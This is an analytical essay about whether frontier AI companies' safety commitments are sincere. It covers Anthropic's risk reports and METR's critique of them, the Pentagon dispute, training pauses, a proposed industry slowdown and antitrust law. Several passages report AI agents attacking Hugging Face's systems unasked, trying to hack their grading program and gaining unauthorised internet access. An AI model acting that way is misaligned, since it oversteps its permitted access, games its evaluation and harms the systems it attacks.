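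In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The next report, published in August, said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in that version.

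The public statement was literally accurate, because a factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but readers would have taken it to mean a lower figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, and thought the public report had understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed it by then.

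METR also published a broader study that day. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that redacting them made METR's work harder to check.

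Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Eight days earlier, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

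Under the policy, Anthropic responds to the threshold partly by keeping records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research and more systematic tests of whether its models are trustworthy. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry in the policy, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

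The August report raises a problem like the one Karnofsky had described, since Anthropic again had a reason to report a number just under a threshold. The new policy reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it, because crossing the threshold can no longer force the company to pause. However, Anthropic gave METR the private report and let METR publish its criticism, which a company intent on hiding the acceleration wouldn't have done. The November admission is weaker evidence of candour, because companies can be sued for leaving important facts out of a share-sale filing, and some investors will be glad to hear that research is speeding up.

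### Does breaking a promise show that it was insincere?

Competition explains much of the retreat. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cited other developers' conduct when they loosened or qualified their policies. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training wouldn't tolerate promises that reduced their returns, even at a company that began with a sincere interest in safety. Their argument is more persuasive because they made it in advance.

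The original promises may still have been sincere. In 2023 a promise to pause required little of any company, because no model was close to the thresholds. A cynical company might have made the promise for publicity and dropped it once it became hard to keep, while a sincere one might have hoped others would follow, then decided that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. If, for example, 90 percent of cynical companies and 60 percent of sincere ones would drop the promise under this much pressure, an observer who started at even odds would lower the probability of sincerity only from 50 to 40 percent.

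Evidence that a company's leaders never expected to keep the promise would count for much more. So would evidence that the leaders let staff describe it as binding while planning to change it. The commenter's account of those conversations raises the second possibility, but the employees may have believed what they said.

Companies can also reply that a safety policy should change as knowledge improves. Anthropic (2026) says it learned a great deal about the benefits and shortcomings of its original policy from more than two years of experience. Revising a policy for this reason is reasonable in principle, since the first policies set thresholds for abilities that nobody yet knew how to test. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep.

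This reply fits some of the revisions, including the dangers that Google DeepMind added and the outside reviews that Anthropic introduced, but it fits poorly with the weakening of promises to pause. Better knowledge of the danger would justify weakening them if the danger had turned out to be smaller than expected, but within months of dropping its promise, Anthropic was telling governments that the danger had grown. Anthropic had instead learned that its competitors wouldn't stop and that governments weren't making them.

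A company that abandons a promise for that reason should want a law that binds its competitors too. Amodei's June 2026 proposal is more consistent with that expectation than Anthropic's later draft bill.

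## What have companies given up for their safety positions?

In February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand, knowing it might lose every customer with a defence contract. That refusal is the strongest evidence so far that a frontier AI company will risk a lot of money for its beliefs, though those beliefs were only partly about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have also withheld models and paused training, but those decisions probably cost less or are easier to explain as commercial decisions.

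### Anthropic's refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

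On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, and stop it from working with anyone affiliated with his department. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Two days later, Amodei (2026) described both threats in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and refused. He pointed out that they contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

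On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, and formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Pentagon officials had also told Anthropic "we are very close here" as they kept negotiating a contract right after the ban.

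On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

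### What the refusal cost and earned

Anthropic's executives described specific losses when they challenged the designation. One customer had paused a $15 million deal and another had cut $5 million from a $10 million deal. Two financial firms wouldn't sign contracts worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at any time. According to AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, the company also lowered its forecast of annual public-sector revenue from more than $500 million to about $350 million.

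Anthropic had good reason to emphasise its losses when it asked judges to lift the ban, and it was more reassuring when it addressed its customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Both accounts could be true if customers were more cautious than the law required. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses were putting "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic. After the September ruling, lawyers advised government contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

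Anthropic grew very quickly despite any business it lost. Rijo's figures imply that its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the designation. The $150 million cut to its public-sector forecast equaled about three days of revenue at the first quarter's rate and less than one day at the third quarter's. Nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the dispute.

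The refusal also brought in customers. *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the ban. Fortune (2026) found that the number of free users had grown by more than 60 percent since the start of the year, though some of that growth came before the ban. About 625,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year would have replaced the lost $150 million.

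But Amodei had to decide without knowing any of this. The California court found that the government's measures threatened to cripple Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which provide much of its computing power, are also defence contractors, so a literal reading of Hegseth's ban could have forced them to stop supplying it. If Amodei saw a 10 percent chance of losing half a year's revenue, the expected loss at the first quarter's rate would be about $950 million, more than six times the cut in the public-sector forecast. He may have put the chance lower if he thought Hegseth was bluffing or expected the courts to step in.

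Publicity doesn't explain the refusal well. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued mostly by private email from December, and both complained in those emails about the "noise" in the press. Amodei also made his case publicly, in a long essay in January and an interview with The New York Times in February. But Anthropic couldn't be sure that defying the government would make its app popular, and defiance would have been a strange way to prepare for a share sale. The company submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, three months after the designation.

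Recruitment is a better commercial explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's hires join because of some responsible practice it is known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. Anthropic might have lost some of these people if it had given in to Hegseth. But OpenAI, which competes for many of the same researchers, signed the deal Anthropic had rejected, even though Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's position. So an AI company could reasonably expect to do well by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

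### Were the limits about safety or politics?

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about safety. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI isn't reliable enough to control them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. If he meant this, Anthropic should relax its limit on this use once the technology is reliable enough.

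His objection to mass surveillance rested mostly on a political belief about how governments should treat their citizens. The US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Making Claude more reliable wouldn't remove this objection, because a more reliable model would be better at surveillance. Anthropic also gave the Pentagon a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

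Neither limit looks particularly left-wing, although Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed Claude to help with foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms had contained both limits from the start, so Anthropic didn't invent the limits to oppose Hegseth. The refusal is therefore good evidence that its leaders will take risks for a moral belief. It is weaker evidence about why they want AI safety laws, because neither limit concerns the disasters those laws are meant to prevent, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

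### Withheld models and rejected customers

Anthropic sells its Fable models to the public but gives only selected organisations access to its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

A company that is short of computing power gives up less by withholding a model than one with chips to spare. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. Suppose a group of chips could earn $100 million running Mythos for the public or $80 million running Fable. Restricting Mythos would cost Anthropic $20 million, because it could run Fable on those chips instead. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the restriction would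 cost $100 million, minus the electricity saved.

Fear of liability could also lead a self-interested company to withhold a model like Mythos. If criminals used it to attack a hospital or a bank, the victims might sue Anthropic. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Critics could also see the restriction as more "doom marketing". Withholding a model would be stronger evidence of conviction if a competitor were selling an equally capable one to anyone who wanted it, because Anthropic would then be losing customers to that competitor.

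Anthropic has also cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up "several hundred million dollars", according to Amodei's February statement. That may be more than the public-sector revenue it lost over the Pentagon dispute. But the figure is Anthropic's own, and Amodei published it while trying to persuade the Pentagon that his company was patriotic. The policy also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude.

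### Delays and pauses in training

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic needed time to improve the model's alignment and to protect it from theft. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

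The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will make little difference to safety. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the group's forecasting model, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. By January its researchers may have found better training methods, which would make up for most of the lost time.

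How much the delay costs Anthropic depends on how late the next model arrives and how much revenue it brings in. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter. If the next model increased that by 10 or 30 percent, the lost revenue would be roughly:

| Extra revenue from the next model | Arrives 3 days late | Arrives 6 weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $55 million | $770 million |
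| 30 percent | $170 million | $2.3 billion |

The percentages are invented, and the table leaves out customers who might switch permanently to a competitor. Even so, the delay could cost Anthropic more than the Pentagon dispute has so far.

Anthropic may also have saved money, because it could serve customers with the chips reserved for pretraining and rent fewer at the high short-term price. The publicity may have helped too. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. The shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, so they may have been recovering anyway, but investors evidently weren't alarmed. Anthropic had already sold its new shares, so the announcement came too late to help the sale. The outside evaluators now working inside the company may be able to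 check whether security and alignment work determined the timing.

Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland considers this more important than the pretraining delay. His group estimates that keeping up the wait while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Anthropic could easily end the experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to safety work. That could be more expensive than either delay, because those researchers are scarce and Anthropic still has to pay them.

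OpenAI has also paused training, but after accidents. When one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes that pause and the stronger containment the company has since introduced.

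Liability explains OpenAI's pauses better than it explains Anthropic's delay. If OpenAI had kept training as before and a second model had attacked another company, a court could have found OpenAI reckless. Even a company that cared only about profit would probably have stopped to find the fault. Eleven days without training or testing its best models may have set OpenAI's researchers back further than a six-week wait for a single training run set back Anthropic's. But Anthropic's delay is better evidence of conviction because, by Amodei's account, no accident prompted it.

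### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. In it, the company warns that the rules it supports could slow its growth. This warning carries more legal weight than the same words in a blog post, because under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the final prospectus misleads them about something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they checked the facts carefully.

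The same law also encourages companies to exaggerate their risks. A company that leaves out a risk may have to pay investors if it materialises, while a warning about something that never happens costs almost nothing. When profits fall short of an optimistic forecast, courts often dismiss the resulting lawsuits if the company had given a specific warning. Anthropic's lawyers were clearly cautious. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

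Statements about the past are more informative, because a company has less reason to invent a past problem than a future one. Lansing quotes Anthropic telling investors that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent competitors. If so, its openness has already put it at a disadvantage. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warns that officials could open investigations, apply rules selectively or treat its staff worse in visa decisions. Anthropic still expects to continue its political advocacy. Telling investors this is a modest sign of commitment, since many of them would probably prefer a quieter company.

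Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. He cites, among other evidence, the company's position that the industry would have to slow down together. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run by six weeks on its own, so either it was more willing to act than the prospectus suggested or it considered six weeks too short to count as a slowdown. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A long waiting period would therefore be a much greater sacrifice than the 14 days it has promised.

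Anthropic's legal structure also gives its leaders some freedom to put safety ahead of profit. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, though Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can together overrule it. Investors who dislike an expensive safety decision will therefore find it hard to reverse, but the arrangement doesn't require the founders to make such decisions.

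## Would an agreed slowdown protect the public or the leading companies?

An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster rival. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together, which would greatly reduce the business each one loses by being cautious. Critics on the left and the right replied that competitors who agree to hold back their products are forming a cartel. The agreement could be both a safety measure and a cartel, because the companies could profit from it whether or not the danger is real.

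### Amodei's proposal and the reaction to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

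He didn't ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
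2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

A few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, and Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Demis Hassabis did too. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

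President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He accepted that AI might need some guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen", and said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two days later Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new regulations while seeking exemptions from antitrust law (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

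On 29 September Trump and six AI companies nevertheless signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine). The White House also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The administration had therefore accepted parts of his plan, but not the slowdown.

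### Why companies race, and who gains if they stop

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to race or slow down for a year. The table shows their profits, using invented numbers.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A $6 billion, B $6 billion | A $1 billion, B $9 billion |
| A races | A $9 billion, B $1 billion | A $4 billion, B $4 billion |

If B races, A earns $4 billion by racing and $1 billion by slowing down. If B slows down, A earns $9 billion by racing and $6 billion by slowing down. A therefore earns more by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and earn $4 billion each, although each would earn $6 billion if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

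An agreement to slow down raises the companies' combined profit from $8 billion to $12 billion. Part of the extra $4 billion comes from spending less on computing. The rest comes from customers, who wait longer for better models and perhaps pay more for the old ones. An ordinary cartel makes money in much the same way, by having its members produce less than they would if they competed.

Whether the public gains from a slowdown depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose an accident would cost the public $1 trillion, and the chance of one each year is 2 percent if both companies race and 0.5 percent if they slow down. Slowing down then reduces the expected damage by $15 billion a year. In the second column below, both chances are ten times smaller.

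| Effect of the agreement | Large danger | Small danger |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit for the companies | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Less expected damage to the public | $15 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cost to the public of higher prices and delayed benefits | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Net effect on the public | $7 billion gain | $6.5 billion loss |

The companies would earn the same extra profit from a slowdown whether the danger is large or small. Their support for one is therefore weak evidence that they believe in the danger, and their profit from it wouldn't show that the danger is small.

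A company that truly feared an accident might still refuse to slow down alone. Slowing down would cost A $3 billion, which might be worthwhile if it made an accident much less likely. But if B took over A's customers and became the more dangerous company, A would have given up the money for almost no reduction in risk. Anthropic made this argument before Amodei's essay, writing that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted. It has since delayed a training run unilaterally, so it evidently thinks a short delay has some value.

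An agreement also gives each company a reason to cheat. If A secretly races for a year while B slows down, A gains $3 billion. If inspectors catch it after a month, it gains only about $250 million. B would then start racing again, and A would earn $2 billion a year less than under the agreement, losing its gain within two months. Frequent inspections can therefore keep companies in a safety agreement, but they would also keep companies in a cartel, where members are always tempted to sell more than they promised.

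### Is such an agreement legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they rule a few kinds illegal without considering any justification, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal pause could fall into that group because the companies would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

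Even if a court did weigh benefits against harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, and argued that this competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them. But the companies would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

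The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, more if every company signs a contract with the same auditor, and the most if the companies make promises directly to one another. The promises, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also good evidence that competitors made a deal.

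Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

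The defendants can answer that executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily agreed to do anything. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, so they could win even if every executive was sincere. The case is therefore unlikely to settle what motivated the executives.

Sources also disagree about how much the companies asked for. Stan describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A narrow waiver might let engineers at different companies share findings about a dangerous ability, whereas a broad exemption might let executives agree on when to release their next models, which would be much more useful to a cartel.

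Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred that the government regulate AI developers in advance. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks current law allows more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). If he is right, companies need an exemption mainly for the limits on how fast they advance, which are the part of the plan that most resembles a cartel.

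### The cartel argument from left and right

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He thinks the industry shouldn't design its own regulation, and cites Lina Khan, Ferguson's Democratic predecessor at the FTC, who has suggested that the agency could do much more with the powers it already has. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks. Noah similarly wants AI regulation but doesn't trust Anthropic and OpenAI to provide it.

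Conservative critics worry more about what the government would do for the companies. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) highlights the demand that AI companies stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel". Erickson cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning about cartels that the government protects. Felstead argues that if Congress required companies to stop at a certain level of danger, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law would make a slowdown lawful, but it wouldn't stop the leading companies from profiting at the public's expense.

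Critics can cite Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that wanted to protect its lead would say this, but so would anyone trying to persuade rivals to join, since few would accept a plan that made every company poorer. Musk's support is harder to explain as an attempt to protect the leaders, because his company trails the other three, but he may have hoped to catch up while they slowed down.

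### Which terms would make it a cartel?

The terms of an agreement are better evidence of whom it protects than the motives of the people who propose it.

| Term | Closer to a safety agreement | Closer to a cartel | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it restricts | Developers of the most dangerous models | Newcomers as well as the leaders | Frontier companies in democracies |
| Newcomers | May catch up | Must stay behind | Depends on how the limit works |
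| Who checks | Inspectors the companies can't remove | The companies, or people they choose | Outside evaluators, at first by voluntary agreement |
| What rivals discuss | Dangers and tests | Prices, customers and release dates | Safety standards and the pace of progress |
| Who can end it | The government | Only the companies | Some coordination would need government support |

The second row may matter most. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a newcomer's scores 60. If a rule lets every company improve by 10 percent a year, the gap grows from 40 points to 44 after one year. If the rule instead bans any model above 110 that year, the newcomer can catch up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when models above a specified level appear, which fits the second rule. Amodei's phrase, "limits on the rate of unchecked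 AI progress", could describe either. A company that mainly feared the most capable models should prefer the second rule, though it might worry about more companies nearing the limit.

Leaving small developers alone would normally weaken a cartel, because they could take customers from its members. But Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips for China, and Anthropic wants limits on distillation. Both policies would make it harder for some outsiders to catch up during a slowdown. There is a sincere reason for the chip controls, since a slowdown that handed the lead to a less careful developer would defeat its purpose. Still, a slowdown with both policies would protect the leading companies from competition more than a slowdown alone.

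The fourth row is a problem for any slowdown, because companies can't agree on a pace without discussing output in some form. Government officials could sit in on the talks and keep prices, customers and launch plans off the agenda. Evaluators inside the companies wouldn't solve this, because their job is to check safety practices.

### Can evaluators inside a company be independent?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators access while keeping some control over what those evaluators can tell the public. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded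 assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it. He thinks the evaluators are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also asks who would pay them. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and they may hesitate to offend a future employer. If their pay matches Anthropic's, the money will probably come from people who have invested heavily in the company. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority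 it has.

METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report, which counts against the idea that METR simply protects the company. However, Anthropic's redactions still left outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators. Such a law could stop a company from removing evaluators who criticise it, which would answer part of Gyges's objection. It could also fund evaluators through an industry-wide fee and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had evaluated. In the same essay, Amodei asked for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress wrote those limits, it could set an expiry date and make the companies justify renewing them. Until then, the companies can end their cooperation whenever they like, but the public would probably need an antitrust case to stop it.

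## How much do political and moral beliefs explain?

Left-right ideology explains few of the positions that AI companies have taken on safety laws. Dario Amodei supported Kamala Harris for president in 2024 and Elon Musk supported Donald Trump, yet both endorsed a slower pace for AI in September 2026. Beliefs about the danger of AI explain more of the companies' positions, and several founders wrote about that danger years before they had a product to sell. But most of those founders also wanted to build the technology themselves, which makes it hard to separate their convictions from their ambitions.

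### Republicans and Democrats

Most Republican voters support AI safety, which they presumably wouldn't if it were a left-wing cause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 citizens in early 2026 whether the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). Navigator Research asked in the autumn whether people wanted more regulation (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Vanderbilt University poll even found Republicans slightly keener on regulation than Democrats (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026).

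Two other polls covered more specific policies. Gallup asked in 2025 whether the government should keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026). The AI Policy Institute asked about a formal review before companies release their most advanced models, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*.

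| What people supported | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI (Vanderbilt, in Axios) | 56% | 61% |
| Safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup, in Public Citizen) | 88% | 79% |
| Review before release (AI Policy Institute, in Miami Herald) | 76% | 64% |
| More regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% |

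Some of these pollsters are not neutral. The AI Policy Institute supports AI safety rules, and Navigator is a progressive project. But Gallup and the two universities also found majorities of Republicans. People can also tell a pollster that they favour safety without giving anything up.

The parties disagree more about slowing down and about China. In an Associated Press poll from September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China. In a Fox News poll in May, six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 percent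 of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but split over whether to accept falling behind to reduce that risk. A testing law could therefore attract voters from both parties more easily than Amodei's proposed slowdown and agreement with China.

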